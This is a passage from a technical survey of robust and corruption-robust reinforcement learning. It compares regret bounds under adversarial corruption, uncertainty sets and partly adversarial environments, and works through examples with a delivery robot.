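| √((1 + C)T) | | 1,229 |
| √T + C | Wei and colleagues | 250 |

A robot that ignores its data and always takes the long route has a regret of 1,000, and only the last bound is below that.

Layering and model selection share a weakness: the random choice of learner must stay hidden from the adversary. Wei and colleagues assume that the adversary decides based only on earlier episodes. If it could see which learner was about to play, it could use its whole corruption budget against the learner with the right guess, and that learner would face more than its share of the corruption.

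Wei and colleagues also prove a bound of min(1/Δ, √T) + C, where the best policy beats every other policy by at least Δ. For the robot, 1/Δ is only 10, but the constants undo this advantage in practice. The theorem has √(βT) in place of √T, and β is more than 2 million for 10,000 deliveries, so that term is far larger than T.

### Why regret has to grow with C

No algorithm can remove the C from √T + C. Suppose one route always delivers on time, another always fails, and the robot doesn't know which is which. The adversary makes both routes fail on the first C deliveries. The robot learns nothing from these deliveries, so whatever rule it follows, it takes the wrong route on average at least half the time in at least one of the two possible cases. Its nominal regret in that case is at least C/2.

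An adversary that sees the robot's choice before acting can do more damage. Suppose there are A routes and only one works. The adversary blocks the working route the first C times the robot takes it. All the routes look equally useless until the robot has tried some route more than C times, so it may have to make about C trips on each of the A − 1 bad routes. Against this adversary, factors such as the SA in CSA are therefore at least partly unavoidable.

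A learner therefore can't recover fully if the adversary corrupts a fixed share of episodes for ever. If that share is 1 per cent, C is 0.01T, and the average loss per episode stops shrinking at around 0.01. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, find a similar floor for the error in estimated values rather than for regret. This floor is of order √ε when an adversary falsifies a share ε of the rewards and the honest rewards may include extreme values.

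### Beyond tables of states

Most practical problems have too many states to list, so the learner must generalise across states. In a linear MDP, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features, such as the distance to the customer and the time of day. A false record in a table distorts only the estimate for its own state and action, but when features are shared, the error spreads to the estimates for other states and actions. Records with unusual features have the most influence. If a delivery robot has made a thousand trips of one or two kilometres and only two trips of twenty kilometres, one false record of a long trip can greatly change its estimate of how success depends on distance.

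Wei and colleagues show that the standard linear algorithms with enlarged bonuses can have regret of order √(CT), about 1,200 for the delivery figures. Their efficient method's bound, √T + C^r, has this form. They also achieve √T + C^a for linear MDPs, but only with an algorithm that is too slow to run. They leave open whether √T + C is possible for more general function approximation.

Later work answered that question by giving less weight to influential records. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, trace the technique to a 2022 paper on linear bandits by He and coauthors, and say that it had since reached general function approximation for learners that estimate values directly. They extend it to learners that estimate the transition probabilities:

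1. For each new record, find how far two plausible models of the environment can disagree about it, relative to how much they disagreed about all the earlier records.
2. If this ratio is high, the record could change the estimated model a great deal, so give it less weight.
3. Fit the model to the weighted records by maximum likelihood, and keep every model that fits nearly as well.
4. Follow the best policy for the most optimistic of these models.

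The weighting also reduces the influence of uncorrupted records with unusual features, so the learner takes longer to learn from them, but it limits how far each unit of corruption can move the estimate. The regret is of order √T + C, with factors that depend on the horizon and on how varied the candidate models are. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order HdC for linear MDPs, so the corruption term is close to the best possible there.

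The C in this result measures the largest relative change in the probability of any next state, unlike the C^a of Wei and colleagues. If the short route's success rate drops from 0.7 to 0.1, its failure rate triples from 0.3 to 0.9, so the change counts as 2 rather than 0.6. The adversary also can't cause a transition that is impossible in the nominal MDP, so the model doesn't cover a landslide on a route that otherwise never fails.

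*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) addresses a harder problem in linear bandits, which have features but only one state. The true rewards may change every round, and a separate corruption may depend on the action the learner has just taken. The target regret is d√T + dC, which matches the known lower bound. The previous best result was larger by a factor of √d in its first term.

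### False rewards are easier than false transitions

Much of the progress since 2021 concerns how differently corrupted rewards and corrupted transitions affect learning. If the transition probabilities stay fixed, the adversary can choose new rewards in every episode without changing the rate at which regret grows. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) proves a regret of order H√(SAT), the best possible when the learner sees rewards only for the state-action pairs it visits. Here S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. If S instead denotes the number of states at each step, the rate becomes √(SAH³T), the same as in an undisturbed environment.

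Their bound has a second term that hardly grows with T but is very large. For a horizon of 10, ten states per step and four actions, this term is at least 6 × 10¹¹, so the bound improves on the trivial bound HT only after some 60 billion episodes. The result establishes how fast regret has to grow, but it doesn't show that a learner can ignore adversarial rewards over a realistic number of episodes.

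When the adversary also interferes with transitions, Jin and colleagues prove a bound of √T + C^P that holds however much the rewards change. The main obstacle is that methods for adversarial rewards divide each observed reward (or loss, in the paper's notation) by an estimated probability of reaching its state. If the adversary diverts the robot to a street it would rarely reach, dividing by that small probability inflates the losses there and makes a policy that rightly uses the street look worse than it is.

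Jin and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a bonus from the estimated losses. The bonus is large for states the learner rarely reaches, and the learner stops applying it after a number of episodes set by C^P. If the learner doesn't know C^P, a version of model selection that also handles changing losses gives the same bound up to logarithmic factors.

Corrupting only the rewards can even add less than C to the regret. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound whose main part is U + √(UC) for learners that see the rewards of every action after each episode. U is smaller when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others. If U is 100 and C is 10,000, the main part of the bound is 1,100.

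This result is consistent with the lower bound of order C because the two define regret differently. The bound of U + √(UC) measures regret with the altered rewards, while the lower bound uses the nominal ones. If the operator actually receives the altered rewards, as when customers change their prices, the smaller bound, U + √(UC), applies. If the altered rewards are forged, the nominal regret can exceed that bound by up to order C.

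### When every transition may be adversarial

No comparable result exists for transitions. If the adversary can choose new transitions in every episode, C^P grows in proportion to T, and a bound of √T + C^P no longer guarantees that the average loss shrinks. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, prove that this difficulty is inherent to the problem, using an example that works like a combination lock.

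Suppose a road has two lanes and H junctions. After each junction one lane is live and the other is dead, and in every episode the adversary tosses a coin at each junction to decide which. A robot in the live lane has two actions, one leading to the next live lane and the other to the dead lane. Which action is which depends on the robot's current lane and on a secret H-bit code that stays the same in all episodes. Once the robot enters a dead lane, it can't return to a live one in that episode. It gets a reward of 1 if it finishes in the live lane and 0 otherwise.

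A fixed policy that uses the code earns 1 every time. But the learner can't work out the code junction by junction. It sees only whether it is in the left or the right lane, and because the live lane is random, both are equally likely whether or not its last action was correct. The only useful feedback is the reward at the end, which a learner guessing at random earns on average once in 2^H episodes. With 20 junctions, there are about a million codes to try.

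With these rewards, a single success reveals the whole code, so the total regret from the search is about 2^H. The problem is harder if the final reward is random and only slightly more likely in the live lane, because the learner then has to try codes many times to tell them apart. For a suitably small advantage, the regret is at least of order min(√(2^H × T), T), which is the lower bound that Tian and colleagues prove. This bound forces the regret to be linear only until T reaches about 2^H, although it is often summarised as showing that sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, is impossible. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, prove that sublinear regret is possible for larger T. Their algorithm's regret is of order √((SA)^H × T), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions at each step, and they give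 a matching lower bound. With two states, two actions and 20 steps, the regret bound drops below T only after about 10¹² episodes, so sublinear regret remains impossible for practical purposes.

Earlier algorithms estimate the average transition probabilities, and Wang, Ji and colleagues explain why that fails. Suppose a robot has to cross two bridges that are both open on half the days and both closed on the other half. It succeeds half the time. Under these averages, each bridge is open with probability 0.5 independently of the other, so the predicted success rate is 0.25. The corruption term in the older bounds covers errors of this kind.

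The algorithm avoids estimating transitions. To evaluate a policy it has not played, it takes a complete recorded episode and multiplies the total reward by the probability that this policy would have chosen the recorded actions, divided by the same probability for the policy that was played. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The drawback is that the learner treats each possible sequence of states and actions separately, and there are about (SA)^H of them.

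Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) point out in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* that interference at a single state in every episode makes the corruption C grow in proportion to T, even if the rest of the environment never changes. The √T + C bound is then useless, so a corruption budget suits attacks that are rare over time rather than permanent ones limited to a few places.

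## Converting one guarantee into the other

An uncertainty set limits the disturbance at each step, and a corruption budget limits the total. Each guarantee still implies something about the other threat, because a small change in transition probabilities changes a policy's value by only a limited amount.

To compare the two guarantees, let each of the H rewards in an episode lie between 0 and 1/H, so that the total reward is at most 1. Wei and colleagues use the same scale. The radius ρ is measured in total variation distance.

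### How far a policy's value can move

Researchers call the basic result the simulation lemma. It limits the difference between the values of one policy in two environments, and Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the sharpest possible version. Their argument, for two environments whose transition distributions differ by at most ρ at every state and action, runs as follows:

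1. Start the policy from the same state in both environments. The expected first reward is the same.
2. At each step, the two next-state distributions agree on at least 1 − ρ of their probability. After t transitions, the distributions over states therefore agree on at least (1 − ρ)ᵗ.
3. The part on which they disagree is at most 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵗ, which is at most tρ. Since no reward exceeds 1/H, the expected reward after t transitions differs by at most tρ/H.
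4. Adding these differences for t = 0 to H − 1 gives a total of at most ρ(H − 1)/2.

Lobel and Parr write the last bound as ε_T × H(H − 1)/4, where rewards are at most 1 per step and ε_T is the full L1 distance. Substituting 2ρ for ε_T and dividing by H gives ρ(H − 1)/2.

For H = 10 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is 0.045. Skipping the approximation in step 3 gives the exact limit, 1 − [1 − (1 − ρ)ᴴ]/(ρH), which is 0.0438. A robot that earns 0.1 for each step on the road reaches this limit if it never leaves the road in one environment and slides into an inescapable ditch with probability 0.01 per step in the other.

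The simple bound becomes useless at ρ = 2/(H − 1), where it reaches 1, the most an episode can be worth. That radius is 0.22 for 10 steps, 0.020 for 100 and 0.0020 for 1,000. For 10 steps, the exact limit at that radius is only 0.59, because the simple bound keeps adding errors at every step even after the episodes in the two environments have completely diverged. In practice, the bound stops being helpful at much smaller radii. For example, a designer who can accept a loss of 0.1 over 10 steps needs a radius of at most 0.022.

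With a discount factor γ instead of a horizon, the simple bound, as a share of the largest possible return, is γρ/(1 − γ). It reaches 1, and so becomes useless, at a radius of 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.010 for γ = 0.99. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as evidence that further progress must come from training simulators differently rather than from tighter analysis of the same gap.

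The bound also depends on when rewards arrive, and the same four steps give it for two other cases. If the whole reward comes at the last step, the bound doubles to ρ(H − 1), or 0.09 in the example. If each reward depends on the next state, as in the delivery example, one more transition counts and the bound becomes ρ(H + 1)/2. For a single delivery (H = 1), this equals ρ, which matches the short route's fall from 0.7 to 0.7 − ρ.

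Other uncertainty sets must first be converted to total variation. A contamination set of weight R lies within total variation R of its centre. A KL set of radius κ lies within √(κ/2), by Pinsker's inequality, and a chi-squared set lies within half the square root of its radius. The earlier examples used a KL radius of 0.023 and a chi-squared radius of 0.048. Both convert to about 0.11, close to the 0.1 drop those sets allow in the short route's success rate.

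Published radii also follow different conventions. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the full L1 distance, and its s-rectangular set caps the sum of these distances over all A actions at Aρ. The whole sum can fall on one action. With four actions and a stated radius of 0.02, the total variation change under a deterministic policy can therefore reach 0.04, which makes the bound for 10 steps 0.18 instead of 0.045.

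### What a nominally optimal policy guarantees

The next results are derivations from the lemma. Let B = ρ(H − 1)/2, and let U be an uncertainty set that contains the nominal MDP and lies within radius ρ of it. For every policy π,

V(π) − B ≤ V_U(π) ≤ V(π).

The left inequality is the lemma, and the right one holds because V_U is a minimum over environments that include the nominal MDP. The best robust value V*_U is therefore at most the best nominal value V*. If π₀ is the best nominal policy, its robust value is at least V* − B, so it is at most B below V*_U. With 10 steps and a radius of 0.01, choosing π₀ without considering robustness gives a worst-case value at most 0.045 below V*_U.

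Lobel and Parr's bound for a policy optimised in the wrong environment is twice as large as the one here, because they compare that policy with the best policy for an environment that may be better than the model. The bound here compares the policy with the best robust value, which cannot exceed the best nominal value, so one of the two errors disappears.

The same inequalities convert regret in both directions. Over T episodes,

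robust regret ≤ nominal regret + TB, and nominal regret ≤ robust regret + TB.

A learner with a nominal regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes therefore has a robust regret of at most 100 + 450 = 550. This bound holds even where learning the best robust policy is impossible. Lu and colleagues give the example of a robot that never sees the ditch during training. In that example, H is 3 and ρ is 0.1, so an ordinary learner's robust shortfall is at most 0.1 of the largest possible return in the limit. No learner can guarantee an average shortfall below 0.01 of that return.

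B limits both how far the nominal policy's return can fall when the environment changes and how much of that loss a robust policy can avoid. The second amount may be much smaller than the first. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives an example in which the best nominal policy earns 100 in the nominal environment. For one s-rectangular set, its worst case is 85.46, while the worst case of the best robust policy is 86.62. The nominal policy can therefore lose 14.54 points, but using the robust policy improves the worst case by only 1.16.

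### Two adversaries with the same corruption total

Two adversaries each act over T = 10,000 episodes of H = 10 steps, and neither changes the rewards. The first moves 0.01 of the transition probability at every step of every episode. The second replaces the transitions entirely, but in only 100 episodes.

When only transitions change, an episode's corruption c_t is H times the largest total variation change at any state and action. It follows that an episode stays inside a total variation set of radius ρ exactly when c_t is at most ρH. For ρ = 0.01 and H = 10, the limit is 0.1.

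| | Steady drift | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes | 10,000 | 100 |
| c_t in a corrupted episode | 0.1 | 10 |
| C^a | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C^r | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Inside the set of radius 0.01 | Always | Not in the 100 episodes |
| (√T + C^a)/T | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (√T + C^r)/T | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Most a fixed policy can lose, averaged over all episodes | 0.045 | 0.01 |

The steady drift stays within the set, so a robust policy keeps its guarantee in every episode. Grand-Clément proves that varying the transitions within a rectangular set does no extra harm to a policy without memory, so the guarantee holds even if the adversary moves a different 0.01 each time.

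For a learner, however, the drift is worse than the blackout in the long run. The drift's C^a is 0.1T, so its regret bound per episode, ignoring constants, falls only from 0.11 after 10,000 episodes to 0.101 after a million. If the blackout does not recur, its bound falls from 0.11 to 0.002 over the same period.

A better algorithm could not remove the lasting loss caused by the drift, as an example with two roads shows. The robot chooses a road at the start and earns 0.1 at every step until it breaks down. The probability of a breakdown is zero on one road and 0.02 per step on the other, but the robot doesn't know which road is safe. The adversary changes both probabilities to 0.01. The two roads now produce identical data, although their nominal values are 1 and 0.915. Either road could be the safe one, and whatever rule the robot follows, it loses an average of at least about 0.043 per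 episode in at least one of those two cases. Over 10,000 episodes, that is about 427.

Defences against corruption may also help little here. If the drift is the same in every episode, an ordinary learner finds the best policy for the altered environment. By Lobel and Parr's result, that policy is within 2 × 0.045 = 0.09 of the best nominal value, slightly better than the corruption bound of 0.1.

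The blackout episodes fall outside the set, so the robust value no longer applies to every episode. But a policy fixed in advance with robust value v still has an expected return of at least v in each of the 9,900 episodes inside the set, and at least 0 in the other 100. Its expected return averaged over all episodes is at least 0.99v, which is 0.792 if v is 0.8. This bound is also a derivation, and it extends to any number of episodes outside the set. If m of the T episodes fall outside, the average is at least (1 − m/T)v, however the other episodes shift within the set.

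Enlarging the set to cover the blackout would give a much weaker guarantee. The radius would have to be 1, which would let Nature send the robot into the ditch after its first step in every episode. The robust value would fall to at most 0.1, even though the attack affects only one episode in a hundred.

The 1 per cent figure holds only for a fixed policy. If the robot is still learning, an adversary can cause losses that continue after the attack ends. In the earlier example, 52 blocked trips led an optimistic robot to incur a regret of about 995, whereas a robot committed to the short route would have lost about 36 from the same blocks. The 1 per cent figure is also an average, which suits a parcel service but not an application where one failed episode is unacceptable.

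The lemma gives another derivation for a designer who knows only C^a. Adding up each episode's largest possible change in value shows that a fixed policy's average return falls by at most C^a(H − 1)/(2HT) from its nominal value. This bound is 0.045 for both adversaries. It overstates the blackout's effect because an episode with a c_t of 10 adds more to the bound than an episode can lose.

Methods that generalise across states may suffer more from a concentrated attack than from a spread-out one, which is why C^r appears in some bounds. For the blackout, the bound √T + C^r exceeds the number of episodes, so it guarantees nothing. Wei and colleagues give an example in which a few influential records do lasting damage. For the first C rounds, the learner chooses between actions +1 and −1, and the adversary reverses the sign of the reward. After that, the learner chooses between two much smaller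 actions, and the records are honest. Suppose C = 100, T = 10,000 and the later actions are +0.1 and −0.1. Each honest record then has a hundredth of the weight of a false one in a least-squares fit. The learner would need about 10,000 honest records to outweigh the 100 false ones, so it takes the wrong action until the end. Widening the confidence margin doesn't help, because the margin is symmetric around the wrong estimate.

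### Why one score cannot replace the other

A policy's robust value V_U(π) is a lower bound on its value V(π) in the nominal MDP. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) uses this bound to decide whether to replace an existing policy. If the uncertainty set contains the true environment and the new policy's worst-case return over that set is above the old policy's return in the true environment, the new policy is certain to be an improvement.

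A guaranteed minimum return does not bound regret. The robust delivery robot loses 0.1 per delivery in the nominal MDP, and more data cannot reduce this loss because the robot would choose the long route even if it had the exact nominal probabilities.

Low nominal regret is equally weak evidence of a high robust value. A single choice between a bridge and a road shows both failures. The bridge is worth 1 when open, as it is in the nominal MDP, and 0 when closed. The road is always worth x, a number between 0 and 1. If the uncertainty set contains both possibilities, the robust policy takes the road and loses 1 − x per episode in the nominal MDP. The best nominal policy takes the bridge and falls short of the best robust value by x. The two losses add up to 1 whatever x is, so a designer can make one small only where the other is large. (With a total variation set of small radius, B would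 cap both.)

Panaganti and Kalathil (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, prove a similar result for long-running tasks. They construct a set of two environments in which the best nominal policy falls short of the best robust value by at least c/(1 − γ), for a positive constant c. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall is at least a fraction c of that maximum.

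Dong and colleagues show that the best nominal policy can even have a lower worst-case value than a policy that acts at random. In the delivery robot example, with a radius of 0.3 on each route, the short route does slightly worse than a fair coin toss between the routes, guaranteeing 0.40 rather than 0.41. These results are consistent with the value-difference bound because their sets are wide enough for B to be large.

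Panaganti and Kalathil also tested the difference in a gambling game. They trained policies with a coin that came up heads with probability 0.6, then lowered that probability. The ordinary policy's success rate fell sharply, and the robust policy did consistently better. In a second game, Frozen Lake, they tried total variation radii from 0.1 to 1.6 and found the best performance at 1.2. By their own definition, total variation cannot exceed 1, so they probably used the full L1 distance, which is twice as large. In that case, the corresponding radius in the bound is 0.6.

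Corruption-robust learning can make the problem even harder to detect. If the bridge closes in a few training episodes, a learner with a corruption budget discounts those closures and returns to the bridge. Discounting them is correct when they are false records or isolated incidents, but they may also be the only warning of what will happen after deployment. Dong and colleagues describe a provider who receives feedback only from a nominal system, while clients keep the details of their systems private. Such a provider could report a nominal regret close to zero and have no evidence about the return a client will get.

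### Model misspecification as common ground

Under model misspecification, no model in the learner's family matches the real environment exactly. For example, a delivery company might assume that its success rate falls linearly with distance, when the true rates deviate from the best line by up to 0.01. This deviation is present in every episode, and more data doesn't remove it.

Both theories can describe this error. In a robust MDP, the fitted model is the centre of the uncertainty set, and the radius is large enough to include the real environment. In corruption-robust learning, the best model in the family is the nominal MDP, and its difference from reality counts as corruption in every episode. With H = 10, a deviation of 0.01 in each transition gives a radius of 0.01 in the robust MDP and a c_t of 0.1 in corruption-robust learning, the same as for the steady drift.

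Wei and colleagues point out that their definition of corruption includes misspecification. C^r is T times an average of the c_t (the root mean square), and no average can exceed its largest term, so

C^r ≤ T × (largest c_t).

If the largest c_t is ε, a regret bound of √T + C^r becomes √T + εT, the usual form in work on misspecification. When every c_t is the same, C^a and C^r are equal, so a bound that depends on C^r is no weaker than one that depends on C^a. In the blackout, the c_t are far from equal. The largest is 10, so εT is 100,000, ten times C^r.

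A guarantee against corruption implies one against misspecification, but the converse does not hold. An algorithm that tolerates a small error in every episode may fail when an adversary concentrates the same total error in episodes of its choice. Wei and colleagues say that, for this reason, earlier model-selection methods for misspecification may not extend to corruption.

Corruption bounds also measure a policy's value in the nominal MDP, which here only approximates the real environment where the company earns its money. It follows from the lemma that measuring regret in the real environment instead adds at most 2B per episode, one B for the learner's policy and one for the policy it competes with. For a deviation of 0.01 over 10 steps, 2B is 0.09.

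The robust approach gives the same number. Every environment in the set is within 2ρ of the real one, so each policy's robust value is at most 2B below its real value. The robust policy has at least as high a robust value as the policy that is best in reality, and its real value is at least its robust value. It therefore loses at most 2B, or 0.09, against the best policy in reality. *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* uses the same kind of argument but weights the model's errors by how often the best policy visits each state, so large errors in states that policy avoids add nothing to the bound.

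By Lobel and Parr's result, a policy that is optimal for the fitted model also loses at most 0.09, so in this shared case the general bounds give no reason to expect the robust policy to earn more in the real environment. The robust policy's advantage is that it comes with the highest return the designer can guarantee in advance from the set alone.

### What transfers

In the table, B = ρ(H − 1)/2, and the figures are for H = 10 and ρ = 0.01. "Within ρ" means the uncertainty set contains the nominal MDP and lies within total variation ρ of it.

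| What transfers | Condition | Loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy's value, from one environment to another | Transitions differ by at most ρ | At most B = 0.045 | Lobel and Parr |
| The best nominal policy, as a robust policy | Within ρ | At most B = 0.045 below the best robust value | Derivation |
| Nominal regret to robust regret, or the reverse | Within ρ | At most B = 0.045 per episode | Derivation |
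| Robust value, as a floor on nominal value | The set contains the nominal MDP | None, but the floor does not bound nominal regret | Definition |
| Robust value, when m of T episodes leave the set | Policy fixed in advance, no negative rewards | At most a share m/T of the guarantee: 1% for the blackout | Derivation |
| Corruption total C^a, as a limit on a fixed policy's loss | Only transitions change | At most C^a(H − 1)/(2HT) per episode: 0.045 when C^a = 1,000 | Derivation |
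| A √T + C^a regret bound, when every training episode shifts within the set | Only transitions change, each by at most ρ | Up to ρH = 0.1 per episode, before constants, however long training lasts | Derivation from the bound of Wei and colleagues |
| Corruption total C^a, as membership of the set | Every c_t is at most ρH | None if the condition holds; otherwise C^a alone does not establish membership | Derivation |
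| Regret against a misspecified model, as regret in reality | The model is within ρ of reality | At most 2B = 0.09 per episode | Derivation |

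## Models between the two: environments that are partly adversarial

Many systems are steady except in one part. Suppose one of the delivery robot's routes uses a ferry that sails on some days and not others, in a pattern nobody can predict, while the roads behave the same way every day. A delivery by ferry earns 1 if the ferry sails and 0 if it doesn't, and a delivery by road earns 0.6. A robust policy that guards against cancellations always takes the road, even if the ferry sails nine days in ten. A corruption budget must count every disturbed day, so it grows with the number of days, and the regret bound becomes too loose to be useful.

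Several models of such cases limit what the adversary can change and measure regret during learning. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors, with T as the number of episodes and H as the number of steps in each.

### Detecting adversarial transitions

In *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) give the learner an uncertainty set U(s, a) for every state-action pair. At some pairs, called adversarial, an adversary may pick new transition probabilities from the set on every visit, and its choice may depend on the history and the learner's strategy. All other pairs are stochastic, with fixed but unknown probabilities. The learner doesn't know which pairs are adversarial, and it sees only the resulting states and rewards.

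Treating every pair as adversarial gives an ordinary robust policy, which is too cautious if most pairs are stochastic, but treating every pair as stochastic can fail badly, as an example from Lim and colleagues shows. Adapted to the delivery robot, with the rewards from their experiment, the example has three roads. The main road earns 0.18 per trip. A side road leads to a fork, which leads to either a clear street, which earns 0.25, or a tunnel. A third road leads straight to the tunnel, which earns 0.25 on good days and 0.01 on bad ones. An adversary controls the fork and the tunnel.

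For the first 20,000 trips, the robot divides its trips equally between the side road and the third road. The adversary sends it from the fork to the clear street and keeps the tunnel good, so every trip earns 0.25. For the next 10,000 trips, the robot takes the side road, and the adversary sends it into a bad tunnel every time. The robot has earned 5,100 in total, while the main road would have earned 5,400.

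The robot still prefers the side road. It has seen 10,000 good trips through the tunnel and 10,000 bad ones, so it values the tunnel at 0.13. Half of its trips through the fork led to the clear street, so it values the side road at (0.25 + 0.13)/2 = 0.19, which is more than 0.18. This estimate is wrong because it ignores that the tunnel's condition depends on how the robot got there. If the adversary makes both phases longer, the loss grows in proportion.

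The algorithm of Lim and colleagues, called OLRM, starts out optimistic and becomes cautious only where it has to:

1. Treat every pair as stochastic.
2. Compute a policy backwards from the last step. For a stochastic pair, use the observed frequencies plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. For a pair already flagged as adversarial, use the worst average over U(s, a).
3. Follow this policy until some pair has doubled its number of visits or fails the test below.
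4. Flag any pair that fails, and return to step 2.

The test compares the value the learner expected after each visit to a pair with the value of the state it actually reached. After n visits, the pair fails if

Σ [expected next value − actual next value] > 5H√(nS log(4SAHτ²/δ)),

where τ is the total number of steps so far and δ sets the acceptable probability of error.

The test therefore checks for outcomes worse than the learner expects rather than for any departure from randomness, which Lim and colleagues justify with the saying "if it is not broke, don't fix it". A ferry that sailed exactly every other day would be non-random, but it would pass because its average matches what the learner expects.

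For a stochastic pair, good and bad luck mostly cancel, so the total shortfall grows only like √n. The probability that OLRM ever flags such a pair is at most 2δ. For an adversarial pair that keeps passing, the test limits the total shortfall to not much more than √n. Once a pair fails, OLRM assumes its worst case when computing later policies, so it can't overestimate the pair again. These losses add up to a regret of order SH√(AHT). UCRL2, a standard optimistic learner, achieves the same rate when every pair is stochastic, and this is √S times the best possible rate for that case. In the journal version, Lim, Xu and Mannor (2016) describe the protection as having "virtually no extra cost".

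Despite that rate, detection can be slow. With four states, two actions, two steps per episode and δ = 0.05, a pair can't fail the test until it has had nearly 11,000 visits, even if every outcome is as bad as possible. The experiment on the three-road example therefore ran for about 8 million steps. UCRL2 earned less than the policy with the best worst case, and the version of OLRM for tasks without episodes earned more. A standard robust policy, which treated every pair as adversarial, did poorly.

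The guarantee also applies only while the learner keeps testing. After the first 20,000 trips in the example, no pair has failed and the robot uses the side road or the tunnel, on either of which it can earn as little as 0.01. If a designer stopped the learning at that point and deployed the current policy, the guarantee would not apply.

### Learning the size of the set

OLRM needs a suitable uncertainty set for every state-action pair. *Practicable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu, 2018) relaxes this requirement by giving each pair a list of nested sets, such as total variation sets with radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The learner has to discover which set the adversary is using.

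For pairs that the learner has already flagged, a second test compares recent outcomes with the worst average that the current set allows. If the outcomes are worse than that average by more than chance can explain, the learner moves to the smallest set on the list that is consistent with them. With high probability, the learner never enlarges a set that already contains the true one.

With at most M uncertainty sets per state-action pair and S states, the regret bound increases by a factor of about (√S + √M)/√S. For 100 states and four radii, this factor is 1.2. If the radius can take any value in a range, regret grows as the number of steps to the power 2/3 instead of 1/2.

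The adversary here is active during learning, so the data can help to set the radius, unlike data from the nominal environment. If the adversary holds back, the learner may settle on too small a set, but it loses little reward as long as the adversary keeps holding back. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also studies learners that don't know the sets in advance, and covers uncertainty in both rewards and transitions.

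In Xu's motivating example, a mail-order retailer decides which customers to send a catalogue, using a model that describes them only by how recently, how often and how much they buy. Factors the model leaves out can make the same customer state lead to different results at different times, even though there is no real opponent.

### Why the comparator is a minimax policy

OLRM's regret compares the reward the learner actually earns with the value of the minimax policy, which has the best worst-case value. The minimax policy is computed with knowledge of which state-action pairs are adversarial and the true probabilities of all the others. Robust regret, the measure used in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), leaves out the rewards the learner actually earns.

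Much of the work on adversarial environments uses a stricter comparator, the best single policy in hindsight for the transitions that occurred. Tian and colleagues show that this policy earns at least as much as the minimax policy would have earned on the same transitions, which is at least the minimax policy's worst-case value. Low regret against this policy therefore implies low regret against the minimax value, but the converse is false. If the ferry sails every day, a robot that always takes the road has no regret against the minimax value of 0.6, but it loses 0.4 per delivery against the best policy in hindsight.

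Lim and colleagues choose the weaker comparator because they consider vanishing regret in hindsight impossible in their setting. They cite a 2009 result by Yu and Mannor that small changes in transition probabilities can make this regret large. Wang, Ji and colleagues have since shown that sublinear regret in hindsight is possible against an adversary that fixes its transitions in advance, but their guarantee requires a number of episodes exponential in the horizon, so it is impractical when episodes are long.

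The combination-lock example of Tian and colleagues shows why the minimax comparator is much easier to match. A learner needs about 2ᴴ episodes to match a policy that knows the secret code. But if the adversary could also change the code every time, no policy could earn more than 1/2ᴴ on average, so a learner would match the minimax comparator by earning almost no reward.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight, among policies that use only the current state, remains intractable even when the learner sees every action of its opponent and the opponent uses only a few policies. If the learner sees the opponent's whole policy after each episode, it can achieve regret of order √T, provided that either the opponent has only a few policies to choose from or the learner is compared with only a few policies.

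Comparisons in hindsight are also harder to interpret when the adversary reacts to the learner. If the ferry operator cancels sailings because the robot has started to rely on them, the record of past sailings doesn't show what a different policy would have earned. The minimax value doesn't have this problem, because it holds against anything the adversary can do within the sets.

A learner can compete with the minimax value even without knowing the sets. In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) study non-episodic games in which the learner sees the opponent's actions but has to learn their effects. Their algorithm's regret is of order √T, where T now counts steps, if the players, whatever they do, visit every state within a bounded average time. Under the weaker condition that the learner always has some way to reach any state, the regret is of order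 T^(2/3). Some condition is necessary, because otherwise an opponent could trap the learner in a bad state before the learner knew to avoid it.

Tian and colleagues go further and assume the learner can't see the opponent's actions. In each state, their algorithm treats the choice of action as a bandit problem with adversarial rewards and keeps an optimistic estimate of the state's value, without estimating transition probabilities. Its regret against the minimax value grows like T^(2/3) however many actions the opponent has, where T is again the number of episodes. OLRM has a better rate, √T, but must be given the uncertainty sets.

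### Adversarial losses with a limit on changed transitions

The √T + C^P bound of Jin and colleagues uses the hindsight comparator and lets losses change without limit. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm and fixes all losses and transitions before learning begins. The corruption term is

C^P = min over P′ of Σ over episodes and steps of [ max over s, a of ‖P_t(· | s, a) − P′(· | s, a)‖₁ ],

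where P_t is the kernel in episode t.

This definition takes as its centre whichever kernel P′ makes the total smallest, so it doesn't require a true, uncorrupted environment. If only the losses change, C^P is 0, whereas Wei, Dann and Zimmert's bound would include every such change and could grow in proportion to T.

If the ferry sails on nine days in ten, the best centre is a ferry that always sails. Each cancellation then adds 2 to C^P, so C^P is 0.2T and this model's bound does not guarantee that the average loss shrinks towards zero.

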